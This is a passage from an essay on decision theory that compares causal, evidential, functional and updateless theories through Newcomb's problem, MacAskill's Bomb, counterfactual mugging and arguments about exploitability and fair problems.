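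The thirder's success is an instance of a general result that Piccione and Rubinstein proved in 1997. If the rest of the world depends on an agent's policy only through exact copies of the agent, a CDT agent with thirder beliefs can always endorse the policy that is best in advance. The same beliefs led an EDT agent to pay for the termite letter. EDT already accounts for what an agent's copies will do, so giving extra weight to situations with more copies counts them twice.

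Cooper and colleagues ask how far this extends when nobody literally runs a simulation. In one of their examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora are in a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora has to choose twice, with no memory of the first time, and her cooperation counts only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

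1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

Theodora would behave exactly like this if she always ran three simulations of Dorothea, copied the majority five times out of six, and did the opposite the rest of the time. So Dorothea can reason as if there were six simulations of her and one real Dorothea, which gives her a 6/7 chance of being simulated.

With these beliefs, CDT allows Dorothea to follow her best policy, cooperating about 88% of the time, which is worth about 2.19 to her. But CDT also allows her to defect every time, which is worth 2.08, or to cooperate about 36% of the time, which is her worst policy and is worth 1.68. CDT can allow a bad policy because the only test is whether an agent that expects to follow a policy would want to depart from it. An agent that chooses by policy would compare the three values and pick the policy worth 2.19.

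The method also requires the forecast to vary smoothly, or at least without jumps, with the agent's probability of each act. A predictor who fills box B only for agents at least 90% likely to take one box would violate this. Acts at different times must also be independent of one another, given everyone's policies. Cooper and colleagues show that neither condition can simply be dropped. If the boxes are transparent, the simulated agent must see a full box as well, so seeing a million dollars no longer proves that the money is there.

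A simulated agent must also care about money that only the real one will spend. And if the predictor doesn't simulate anybody, it is unclear why the agent should think it might be simulated. Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps an agent should identify with anything it believes will act exactly as it does. Schwarz, in whose example Stormy predicts Donald from his character alone, would not accept this. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doesn't think an agent's doubts about whether it is simulated can save CDT. He favours one-boxing because one-boxers get the million, which he would expect however the predictor worked.

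### A bomb in plain sight

The best-known objection to following an earlier policy is MacAskill's Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a bomb, and taking that box means burning slowly to death. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you to forecast your choice. She put a bomb in the left box if she forecast that you would take the right one, and put nothing in it otherwise. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion forecasts. She left a note saying she forecast that you would take the right box. You are the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so you have nobody to deter and no reputation to protect.

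EDT and CDT agents pay the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT tells you to take the left box and burn.

This depends on what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty left box, an agent choosing a policy can simply take the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left one holds a bomb. The predictor will nearly always forecast "left" for such an agent, and in the rare case where she is wrong, the agent pays $100 and lives. The objection works only in the version in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, where the predictor forecasts what you would do on seeing a bomb in the left box.

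In that version, let *e* be the chance of a wrong forecast and *L* the value you place on your life in dollars. If there is no bomb, you take the left box for free. The two policies for what to do on seeing a bomb have these average costs:

- Take the left box: *e* × *L*
- Take the right box: (1 − *e*) × $100

So policy choice takes the bomb unless *L* is more than about $100/*e*.

| Chance of a wrong forecast | Policy choice takes the bomb if life is worth less than |
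|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $9,900 |
| 1 in 1 million | about $100 million |
| 1 in a trillion trillion | about $10²⁶ |

The world economy produces roughly $10¹⁴ a year, so $10²⁶ is about a trillion years of its output. If policy choice is right, anyone who values their life at less than $10²⁶ should take the bomb. The calculation is the same as for mechanical blackmail, with $100 as the demand and death as the damage.

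Defenders of FDT reply that an agent with this policy almost never sees a bomb. If it values its life at $10 million, the policy costs it a hundred-quadrillionth of a dollar on average and saves it $100. They compare the person facing the bomb to a gambler who takes a bet at very good odds, loses, and wrongly concludes that the bet was foolish.

But unlike the gambler, who has already lost, the person facing the bomb can still avoid it by paying $100. MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs says that an agent who is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the highest payoff. The principle applies here even if such agents rarely see a bomb, because this agent is looking at one now. MacAskill anticipates the objection that nobody should be completely certain of anything, and replies that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well. It is hard to see what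 could persuade someone facing the bomb to take the left box, unless they already thought that a decision theory should judge dispositions rather than acts.

The case relies on extraordinary trust in the predictor. Suppose that before seeing anything, you thought there was a small chance, *f*, that someone would set up this scene with a false note and a bomb that was there whatever you would do. A policy of taking the left box would then kill you in those cases too. If your life is worth $10 million to you, policy choice requires taking the right box whenever *f* is above about one in 100,000. Most people would think a hoax far more likely than that. So Bomb shows that policy choice can require a terrible act, but it gives little reason to think it would ever require one of a sensible person.

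Under the simulation argument, a CDT agent's choice here oddly depends on which box it expects to take. If it expects to take the right box, it thinks it is about equally likely to be real or simulated. Taking the left box would save $100 if it were simulated and kill it if it were real, so it takes the right box. If it expects to take the left box, a real bomb should be very rare, so it concludes that it is almost certainly the simulation. It also believes that choosing the right box there would leave a bomb for its real self to set off, so it takes the left box. Each expectation confirms itself, and the agent's beliefs give it no basis for choosing which to start with.

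### Paying for a toss that went the other way

In Bomb, an agent that follows its policy is harmed about once in 10²⁴ cases. In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, the agent pays half the time. A predictor, Omega, tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed tails. The agent knows all this. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the $100.

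With a perfect predictor, the two policies are worth:

- Pay: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
- Refuse: $0

She could be much less reliable than that, and paying could still be the better policy. If her reliability is *r* for both payers and refusers, paying is better when 5,000 × (2*r* − 1) is greater than 50, which means *r* is above 50.5%.

Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $100, so EDT and CDT agents refuse. The online entry *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that they would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss. At that point, either would have spent up to $4,950 on a contract binding it to pay. A UDT agent pays without a contract. *Another attempt to explain UDT* explains this with two universes of equal weight, one for heads and one for tails. The agent's decision affects both, and learning which one it is in doesn't change the weights.

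Half of all payers end up handing over the $100, so they can't reply that such cases almost never arise. In Bomb and in the transparent box problem, an agent that departs from the forecast knows that the predictor made a mistake, but a payer who sees tails could be in the same position with an infallible Omega. Payers have to defend their loss as the price of a policy that makes money when the coin lands heads, even though they know it landed tails.

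This may be less convincing when the prize is small. If Omega had offered $101 for heads, the policy of paying would gain 50 cents on average, and a UDT agent would still hand over the $100. Someone who cares about what would have happened, but less than about what did, might pay when the prize is $10,000 and refuse when it is $101. Abram Demski, who defends UDT, has suggested allowing for such an agent by supposing that it wants good results in the real world in particular. How the coin landed would then be partly a question about what the agent values. He says he hasn't worked out the details.

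Refusing doesn't lead to a sure loss, because a refuser does $100 better than a payer if the coin lands tails and $10,000 worse if it lands heads. An updating agent can therefore refuse the mugger without this exposing it to a money pump, though it must accept that it would earlier have paid for a contract to stop itself from refusing.

### Which beliefs count as the earlier ones

Policy choice ranks plans by the probabilities the agent held "before observing", a time that is obvious in the usual examples but not in real life. Meacham considers three candidates for the initial credences in his formula: the first credences the agent ever had, which he finds an arbitrary choice; the credences the agent ought to have had with no evidence, which he prefers; and the initial credences of an ideal person in the agent's situation. He also gives a variant for agents that don't know their initial credences,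 which averages over what the agent now thinks they might have been.

Carlsmith finds it extremely unclear what any of this would imply. One problem is how far back to rewind our beliefs. Many people grew up in a religion they have since rejected, and wouldn't want to be bound by plans that made sense to them as children. The required beliefs may also be ones that nobody ever held. In his version of counterfactual mugging, Omega uses a digit of pi in place of a coin. The agent has to evaluate its policy as if it knew about Omega's scheme but not the digit, even though it may have learned the digit years before it heard of Omega. And if it can forget one mathematical fact, it isn't clear which others it should keep.

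Using more recent beliefs to choose a plan makes the agent's behavior less strange but also protects it less. An agent that ranks its plans by what it believed yesterday won't pay a mugger whose coin it saw land last week. If it already knew yesterday that a threat had been made, its plan won't lead it to refuse the threat either. An agent that ranks its plans by its current beliefs is an updating agent.

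An agent that chooses its policy in advance can lose money because of a mistaken initial credence, even after it learns the truth. Suppose it starts with a 1% credence in a god who gives $10,000 to anyone who would burn $100 on discovering that there is no such god. It then makes that discovery. By its initial credences, the policy of burning the money is worth 0.01 × $10,000 − 0.99 × $100, or $1, on average, so it burns the $100. An agent that updated on the discovery would keep the money. Evidence against the god can't change the first agent's choice, because the policy's value comes entirely from the possibility that the evidence has ruled out, which the agent still weights at 1%.

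A swindler can exploit the same weakness. He tells the agent that he is Omega and that his coin landed tails, then asks for $100. If the agent's prior probability that such a person is genuine was above about 2%, its policy is to pay. EDT and CDT agents lose nothing to him, because they wouldn't pay the real Omega either.

An agent that chooses a policy in advance can still limit its losses to the swindler, because a good plan takes his record into account. Suppose the agent initially thought he was equally likely to be genuine or to say "tails" every time. Paying after *n* tails in a row is part of the best plan only while $4,950/2ⁿ is greater than $100. The agent pays six times, loses $600, and then stops. An agent that planned to pay anyone claiming to be Omega, whatever their record, would keep paying for ever.

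A swindler who asks only once leaves no record, and he can name any prize. If he says that heads would have brought the agent a billion dollars, a prior probability of one in five million that he is genuine is enough to make the agent pay. The agent is safe only if it gave larger promises proportionally lower probability from the start. Otherwise, later observations of the coin won't help, because it always lands tails.

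Demski conceded in 2026 that UDT's dependence on a prior is a real disadvantage. Given a prior, UDT specifies the best procedure for a wide range of problems, but the problems don't include a prior. EDT and CDT may do well in fewer problems, but they need only the agent's present beliefs (and, for CDT, some causal information). He thinks this disadvantage matters little for agents that already have a prior, such as idealised Bayesian agents, and a lot for agents whose basic concepts change as they learn. A possible repair he mentions is to make the prior part of the agent's current state, alongside its updated beliefs.

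Neither he nor Carlsmith gives up on policies for this reason. Carlsmith would happily pay the driver in the desert, and he doesn't think violating Guaranteed Payoffs is a decisive objection. But he worries that an agent willing to accept a certain loss no longer has a useful check on bad reasoning. The swindler example supports this worry, since a rule against knowingly paying for nothing would have stopped the swindler at the first $100.

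Another response to a doubtful prior is to rely on more than one. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small learning agent that can hold a set of hypotheses without assigning them probabilities, and that picks the policy whose worst-case outcome is best. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent keeps a record of what its policy would have earned in them. This record is meant to keep its later choices consistent with its original plan.

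In a Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $10, the agent took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, as it should have. This was a modest test, because the programmers had given the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. The box was also closed, so the agent never had to stick to a plan after seeing a reason to abandon it.

The agent's caution could reduce its reward in another of their experiments, where the more rewarding of two options sometimes carried a hidden risk of a rare catastrophe. When nearly all the worlds were dangerous, the cautious agent met a catastrophe in 4% of runs, compared with 65% for an ordinary Bayesian agent that initially thought danger unlikely. When nearly all the worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent's prior reflected this, the cautious agent typically fell 39.6 points short of the best possible total reward, compared with 0.4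 for the Bayesian agent.

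## Whether being exploitable shows that a theory is wrong

An agent that pays a blackmailer, a postman and a seller of empty boxes seems to be reasoning badly. To turn that impression into an argument against the agent's theory, a critic needs four premises:

- Agents who follow the theory foreseeably lose.
- Another way of choosing was open to them and would have avoided the loss.
- The loss comes from their choices, and not from the situation they were in.
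- A correct theory would not recommend choices that lead to such losses.

All four premises seem easy to accept in the traditional money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up holding what he started with. Nobody has to predict what he will do, and he could have kept his money by refusing to trade. When a predictor arranges the situation, each premise can be disputed.

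### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The oldest version of the argument is a taunt. One-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", and David Lewis used the question as the title of a 1981 paper. Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers face the ordinary Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Box B is full | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $1,001,000 |
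| Box B is empty | 10 people get $0 | 990 people get $1,000 |
| Average | $990,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers point to the bottom row. Causal decision theorists compare people within each of the other rows, where two-boxers always do $1,000 better. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that one-boxers' tendency to walk into better rooms is irrelevant. Lewis gave a similar answer, as did Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who wrote one of the founding papers of causal decision theory. On this view, two-boxers end up poor because the predictor left them less to choose from. James Joyce adds that two-boxers, unlike one-boxers, make the best of the situation they are in.

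Joyce also gives a version of the problem that makes this reply more persuasive. A rich psychologist stops you on Monday on your way to the bank and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. He tells you that on Friday he deposited a million dollars in your account if he expected you to refuse the bill. Refusing it now doesn't affect whether he made the deposit.

People often sum up the causal reply by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, thinks this is a mistake that Gibbard, Harper and Lewis didn't need to make. The predictor rewards people she expects to take one box. If one-boxing is irrational, she rewards an irrational choice, but rewarding irrationality as such would be a different experiment. In Greene's view, anyone who judges rationality by the effects of acts should just accept that rational agents end up worse off.

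One weakness of the reply is that the agent may have been offered so little because of how it chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent two binding contracts. One commits it to taking one box, and takes effect before the predictor makes her forecast. The other commits it not to smoke in the lesion case, and takes effect before any cancer spreads. The agent would gladly sign the first contract and refuse the second. So even by CDT's standards, being a predictable two-boxer is unlike having a lesion or dark hair. Schwarz accepts that it makes sense to count such effects when they come from the agent's own dispositions. He thinks they matter for what sort of agent an engineer should build, but denies that they settle what an agent should do once it faces the boxes.

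Whether an agent loses "foreseeably" also depends on whether its beliefs are accurate. Greene notes that Nozick's original problem describes only the agent's enormous confidence in the predictor, which doesn't determine what anyone will actually win. The averages in the table follow only if the agent's beliefs match the real chances. Greene makes this assumption explicit because he thinks it would be absurd to fault a theory for losses that come from false beliefs, like blaming a flu treatment for not curing people who only think they have flu. By the same standard, if a swindler poses as Omega and collects $100 from a policy-choosing agent, this shows that the agent had a bad prior, but not that its theory is bad. Critics of policy choice may find this too generous, since they object to the theory's reliance on that prior.

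### Money the loser could have kept

Oesterheld and Conitzer distinguish missing a prize from voluntarily handing over money. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent only misses a prize. It expects box B to be empty, so it would never pay more than $1,000 to play. Missing a prize generally proves little about a theory, because anyone who dislikes the theory can offer a prize to people who don't follow it. Offering such a prize can't make the theory's followers hand over money they could have kept.

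Oesterheld and Conitzer also give a practical reason for the distinction. Few people expect to meet Newcomb's predictor, so a two-boxer need not worry much about missing out on the million. But an agent that hands money to other people gives them an incentive to seek out that agent.

These two reasons don't always pick out the same cases. The following table applies them to the cases from earlier sections.

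| Case | Who loses | What else the agent could have done by then |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | A CDT agent misses $1,000,000 | Leave the $1,000 behind as well |
| Mechanical blackmail | An EDT or CDT agent pays $1,000 | Refuse, and lose $1,000,000 |
| The termite letter | An EDT agent pays $1,000 | Keep it, with the house in the same condition |
| Two boxes at $1 each | A CDT agent loses 25 cents on average | Buy nothing |
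| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | A UDT agent pays $100 | Keep it |
| Bomb | An FDT agent burns to death | Pay $100 and live |

The victim of mechanical blackmail has no way to keep what it has, so a causal decision theorist can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that the agent made the best of a bad situation. But the blackmailer profits, which gives people an incentive to put such agents in that situation. The termite letter and the two boxes are stronger objections to the theories they target, because the agent could have kept its money, and somebody else profits when it doesn't.

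The last two rows are awkward for anyone who hopes that this distinction will favour policy choice, because the UDT agent gives away $100 it could have kept and the agent facing the bomb gives up its life. A defender can reply that nobody profits from treating agents this way, since the genuine Omega loses $4,950 on average to each agent who would pay, and Bomb's predictor gains nothing from a death. That is a fair answer to the charge of exploitability, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks that giving up a sure $100 for nothing is irrational whoever benefits.

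### Turning the taunt on one-boxers

EDT agents do well in Newcomb's problem, so defenders of EDT often ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. Isaacs and Levinstein use their Torture case, in which a prisoner pays to rig a warning light, to ask evidentialists the same question. Their argument follows the form of one by Ahmed and Price. Never paying has a better average result than always paying, and everybody can see this, so EDT recommends the foreseeably worse option.

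Payers and non-payers face torture equally often, and payers also lose money, so the evidentialist can't reply that non-payers had better opportunities. He can say only that payers face torture on a smaller share of the occasions when they see a red light, and this is true only because they cause extra red lights.

Counting occasions is at least consistent. In Newcomb's problem each person chooses once, so counting people and counting occasions give the same averages, and an evidentialist can claim to have been counting occasions all along. Torture therefore doesn't show that he contradicts himself, but it does show that EDT can maximise a quantity that nobody has reason to care about. This fits Isaacs and Levinstein's conclusion about the whole debate: every sensible theory is best by its own standard, so the strongest argument against one is a case that makes its standard look foolish.

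Gallow tries to do this with an orphan called Oliver, who will receive whatever the agent wins. The agent must pick one of two closed boxes. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $100 in box L if she expected the agent to choose it, and nothing otherwise. Box M always holds $10 more than box L. Oliver can see inside both and begs for M, as he would whatever he saw. An EDT agent ignores him, because it expects $90 from taking L and $20 from taking M.

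The producers of the show then offer to let Oliver reveal the contents. The agent declines because it knows it would then take M. The producers threaten to take $60 from Oliver unless the agent listens, but it still declines, because $90 minus $60 is more than $20. The agent therefore spends Oliver's money to avoid hearing what he wants and why, even though it cares only about his welfare.

An Oliver whose agent follows EDT still averages $30, compared with $20 for one whose agent follows CDT, even though this looks terrible. An evidentialist can therefore still ask why the second Oliver isn't rich. But he can't easily explain the $60 that an agent would have saved by taking box L whatever it heard.

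### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that somebody can rig a problem against any theory. Their example is "alphabetical decision theory", which tells agents to choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Its followers would do well if a predictor rewarded exactly the people who followed it, but that is no reason to adopt it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore compare theories only on fair problems, in which the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reason.

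Greene has a similar condition, which he calls theory-extensionality. It requires that the rule for rewards and punishments not refer to the agent's decision theory, though it may refer to what the agent does or is predicted to do. We learn nothing about how well CDT works from a demon who kills its followers. Greene compares the demon to someone who poisons every patient taking a drug and then reports that the placebo did better.

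The widely discussed 2026 blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues that Newcomb's problem fails any such test. It describes a predictor who gives a million dollars to people who would take two boxes if they ever faced Newcomb's problem. This seems rigged in favour of CDT, and the post argues that Newcomb's problem ties money to people's decisions in the same way. The comparison isn't quite right, because the prize in the invented case depends on a choice in some other problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares's definition rules out, whereas the prize in Newcomb's problem depends on the choice the agent is making.

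Yudkowsky and Soares themselves found a more serious flaw in the definition. Suppose somebody has a copy of Fiona, an agent that follows FDT, and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, while agents that follow other theories may win. Her beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour, so the problem counts as fair, yet it is obviously rigged against her. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing Fiona's result with a CDT agent's result in a game that punishes copying CDT agents, but they don't know how to find the matching game in general, or whether one always exists. They would like a formal test of fairness but don't have one.

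Schwarz objects to the definition on different grounds. Which problems count as fair, and so which theory does best in them, depends on what it means for an outcome to "depend only on" the agent's behaviour. If it means that the behaviour is good evidence of the outcome, EDT will often do best. If it means something closer to causal influence, a two-boxer will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in box B, which the agent can't control. Schwarz can see a reading on which FDT agents do best in many fair problems, though not all, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

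His own case against FDT, Procreation, shows the difficulty. You are deciding whether to have a child, which you know would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having the child. A CDT agent with the same father remains childless and has a much better life.

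Causal decision theorists and FDT agents will disagree about whether the outcome here depends only on your behaviour. A causal decision theorist will say that your existence depends on your father's behaviour, not yours. An FDT agent will say that you and your father ran the same procedure, so its output is your behaviour in both cases. FDT's supporters can add that if your ancestors had all been CDT agents, you would probably never have been born, and so could not have benefited from being childless. But this argument helps only if one already agrees that agents should get credit for their own births.

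So nobody has a test of fairness that all sides could accept in advance, which makes it hard to assess the claim that FDT outperforms its rivals in every fair problem. The 2026 post also objects that FDT can't outperform anything until somebody explains how to work out its recommendations. Greene doubts that any theory is best in every suitable problem. These difficulties weaken the charge of sure loss less than they weaken the comparison of winnings, because the charge compares an agent's result with what the same agent could have had.

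### Acts or procedures

Much of the disagreement is about what a decision theory is supposed to evaluate. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* borrows some distinctions from moral philosophy. An act utilitarian judges each act by its results. A rule consequentialist judges acts by whether they follow the rules with the best results, so the right act need not itself have the best results. A theory can also set the standard of success without being a good guide to follow. Checkmate is the standard of success in chess, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who also knows not to bring her queen out too early.

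MacAskill objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never say whether FDT judges acts, agents or procedures, and that they shift between these when they claim that it gets the most utility. If the claim is about acts, Bomb refutes it, because paying $100 is better than burning to death. If it is about what kind of agent to be, causal decision theorists can agree with much of it. Parfit in effect did so when he argued that it can be rational to make yourself someone who will later act irrationally.

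Greene proposes to settle the matter by treating decision theory as an experimental science. An experimenter varies one thing, holds fixed whatever it doesn't affect, and observes the result. A test of *acts* in Newcomb's problem holds the contents of the boxes fixed and varies what people take. Everyone who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than they otherwise would. A test of *decision theories* varies the theory that people follow and has them face accurate predictors. Those whose theory recommends taking one box then get the million. Both experiments are causal, so on this account one-boxers and two-boxers need not disagree about how to calculate expected utility, and the question is which experiment measures rationality.

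His test distinguishes predictors from lesions without appealing to intuition. Changing a person's decision theory changes what a good predictor will forecast, but not whether the person has a lesion. So a person loses nothing by following a theory that recommends smoking.

Greene favours testing theories because he finds it odd to treat rationality as a handicap. False beliefs, weak abilities and bad luck can keep people from getting what they want. Among people who are equal in these respects, he thinks the most rational are those who tend to do best.

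But an experiment on theories needs a starting point, and it is hard to choose one. Greene puts it at the moment when the agent could first adopt a theory. If the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, the experiment tests whatever produced the agent, not the agent's rationality. The causal version of Meacham's cohesive decision theory has a related problem. An agent that sets aside all its evidence doesn't know whether the forecast has been made yet. With the usual prizes and a nearly perfect predictor, it should plan to take one box only if the probability that the forecast is still to come is more than about one in a thousand. Greene doubts that anyone without evidence could have a definite probability for that. He thinks FDT may avoid the problem, since it doesn't depend on when things happen.

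Oesterheld and Conitzer give a sillier example. On Thursday an agent decides whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday a predictor scans the agent's brain, and on Saturday the agent faces Newcomb's problem. If the agent follows the plan CDT would have chosen just before its first decision, it takes one box, because that plan dates from before the scan. Without the peppermint decision, its first decision comes on Saturday, after the scan, so it takes both boxes.

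Even if these difficulties have solutions, showing that a procedure gets the best results does not show that an act it recommends is rational. Parfit's man with the robber in his house had good reason to take the drug, but nobody concludes that his raving was sensible. The 2026 post gives another example, in which a predictor with 99.9% accuracy has put everyone in the world to sleep. She wakes only those who she predicts will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later for no benefit. You wake up, and thirty years pass. According to the post, FDT recommends that you cut off your leg.

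This case is like Parfit's hitchhiker, except that the agent loses a leg instead of $1,000, and there is no driver who receives the payment and deserves it. In Bomb, the disaster happens only if the predictor makes an extremely rare mistake, but here nearly everyone who follows the policy loses a leg. Someone who would pay the driver out of honesty or gratitude has no reason to cut off the leg, but someone who would pay because people who pay do better seems committed to cutting it off, provided that waking up is worth more than the leg. I know of no defence of FDT that makes this easy to believe.

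Schwarz would instead judge a theory by how well its agents do across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how they came to face them. On that measure, selfish CDT agents usually do better than selfish FDT agents, because they take the extra $1,000 and pay the small ransom. He admits that he can't prove his measure is better. Greene's preferred test rests on a view about rationality that Schwarz doesn't share, so neither test is a neutral way to decide between the theories.

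### Advice and design

Demski (2026) draws a similar distinction between advice and design. An adviser takes an agent's beliefs and available acts as given and asks which act is best. A designer asks how well a decision procedure would perform if someone installed it in an agent. CDT and EDT seem natural to the adviser, and UDT to the designer.

Demski's main contribution is an account of what a decision problem is. A decision procedure takes a set of beliefs and a list of available acts, and returns an act. A decision problem is a process, possibly random, that accepts any such procedure and produces a world and a payoff. The process can use what the procedure would do in various circumstances, including some that never arise, but it can't read the procedure's code. This account builds in much of what Greene and the defenders of FDT wanted from fairness. But it doesn't exclude the game that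 punishes copying Fiona, because a process can contain a copy of Fiona and compare its output with the procedure's without reading any code.

Demski then calls a problem *calibrated* for an agent if the beliefs it gives the agent are true when that agent faces it. The smoking lesion isn't calibrated for CDT. Suppose a CDT agent learns that people with the lesion usually smoke and people without it usually don't. If everyone in the population follows CDT and enjoys smoking, they all smoke, and the statistics are false. If the statistics come from other people, they don't apply to this agent. He thinks it unfair to give an agent a false description and then criticize its choice.

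When an agent's way of choosing makes the description of a case false, he usually counts that in the agent's favour. A blackmailer who never errs never sends a letter to someone who would refuse, so nobody can object to refusing by describing a refuser who is ruined. This doesn't answer Schwarz, whose blackmailer sometimes errs.

Calibration comes in two strengths, and they pull in different directions on updating:

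| | Observation calibration | Subjective-state calibration |
|---|---|---|
| May a predictor consider what the agent would do on seeing a full box when no full box exists? | Yes | Only if the agent allows that it may be in the predictor's imagination |
| Which agents does this suit? | Those that choose by policy | Those that update |

Under the stricter test, an agent looking at a full box may believe only that it *seems* to see one. It can then reach the profitable answer while still updating, much as a CDT agent can if it thinks it may be a simulation. Demski prefers the weaker test because it admits more problems, though he leaves open that both tests may admit the same ones. He also grants that real agents are often badly mistaken about their circumstances, and that a fuller account would need to describe how they learn.

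Lewis rejected any such requirement because he wanted a decision theory that could also be used to advise people who are somewhat irrational, especially those who don't know themselves well. Demski answers that nobody designs an agent with that flaw on purpose. That is true, but people who need advice already have their flaws, and a theory that applies only once they are calibrated won't help them much.

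One view is that the two sides are answering different questions and may both be right. MacAskill leans towards this, and so does the 2026 post, on the grounds that decision theories tell us which decisions are wise, not how to program an AI. Demski disagrees. He argues that an agent is a thing whose parts mostly work towards the same ends, as a shark's skin and heart do, and that an agent's decisions are among its parts. On his view, good advice about one decision shouldn't make it work against the others.

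### One agent at odds with itself

Gallow accepts that an agent's decisions can conflict without any of them being irrational, as in his $60 swap. He therefore rejects the premise that a correct theory would never lead to a sure loss. He thinks such a loss gives an agent a reason to look for ways to bind itself, but not to change its theory.

Greene thinks anyone who judges only acts should reach this conclusion. Some philosophers excuse Eve, who loses Eden over Satan's apple, by saying that she suffers because she cannot bind herself. Greene finds this no better than saying that Newcomb's predictor punishes rationality. Each of Eve's choices was the most effective one available, so if only the effects of acts matter, she did nothing that needs excusing.

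The problem with Gallow's defence is that the man who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can also use it. Each of his swaps gets him something he prefers at the time, and he too can blame his inability to bind his later self. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are Dutch books, and that it would be odd to follow such arguments as far as expected utility and no further. A causal decision theorist can defend expected utility on other grounds, such as the representation theorems Schwarz mentions, which derive it from simpler rules about preference. But the theorist then has to explain what is wrong with the man's preferences without appealing to the money they cost him.

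*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, a blog post defending FDT, presents the conflict as an argument between today's self and tomorrow's. Tomorrow you will face the transparent boxes. Today you want your later self to leave the $1,000 behind, because then you will almost certainly be a millionaire. Tomorrow's self replies that the million is either there or not, and that the choice belongs to tomorrow's self. The post asks why tomorrow's self should automatically win, given that both are you. That is a fair question, but tomorrow's self has one claim that today's lacks, because it knows what is in the box.

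### Something each theory gives up

The post's main argument is that every theory on offer has to abandon a principle that sounds obvious. It states them roughly as follows:

- **Statewise Dominance.** If you would prefer one act whichever of several facts you learned, and your choice has no effect on those facts, prefer it now.
- **The Guarantee Principle.** Don't take an act that forces a worse result on you when another leaves you able to secure a better one.
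- **Causal/Evidential Dominance.** If you are certain what each act will bring, take the one that brings more.

EDT violates Statewise Dominance by recommending one-boxing, and as a result its followers pay to avoid information. The post adds a new exploit, OR blackmail. You think there is a 50% chance that your house has termites, which would cost you $100,000. A reliable predictor emails you to say that you have termites or you will pay her $1,000, or both, and that she would not have written otherwise. If you refuse, you almost certainly have termites. If you pay, the chance stays at 50% and your expected loss is $51,000, so an EDT agent pays. With the original termite letter, paying is at least evidence that the house has no termites, but here it is not.

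CDT violates the Guarantee Principle. The post uses a case by the philosopher Jack Spencer, which works with the following prizes. An agent chooses one of three boxes, and the third always holds $40. If a predictor expects the agent to take the third box, she puts $50 in each of the first two. If she expects it to take one of the first two, she leaves that box empty and puts $100 in the other. The first two boxes always hold $100 between them, so a CDT agent values at least one of them at $50 or more and never takes the $40. If she predicts well, the agent nearly always gets nothing. Now suppose the agent first chooses between entering the room with these boxes and entering another room where it will receive $20. It foresees that it would pass up the $40 and probably get nothing, so it takes the $20, although it could have entered the first room and taken the $40.

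FDT takes the bomb because it keeps both of those principles and gives up Causal/Evidential Dominance, which is close to MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs. The post replies that changing the prizes can make CDT look just as bad. With suitable prizes, a CDT agent will always burn to death in one room when it could have gone into the other and had a cookie, whereas an FDT agent facing MacAskill's predictor almost never burns.

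That difference in how often a person has to choose between $100 and a fire matters a great deal to someone who judges procedures, but not to someone who judges acts.

Giving up the third principle doesn't commit anyone to FDT, as the post acknowledges. The philosopher David Gauthier once held that it is rational to carry out any plan that was worth adopting. By 1993 he held a weaker view, that you should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. An agent who follows this view pays the driver, since otherwise it would have died in the desert. It leaves $1,000 behind when it sees a million, and it pays $100 to avoid the bomb. The sender of the mechanical blackmail letter writes to it because she can foresee that it will give in. Once the letter has come, refusing would leave the agent far worse off than if it had never planned to refuse.
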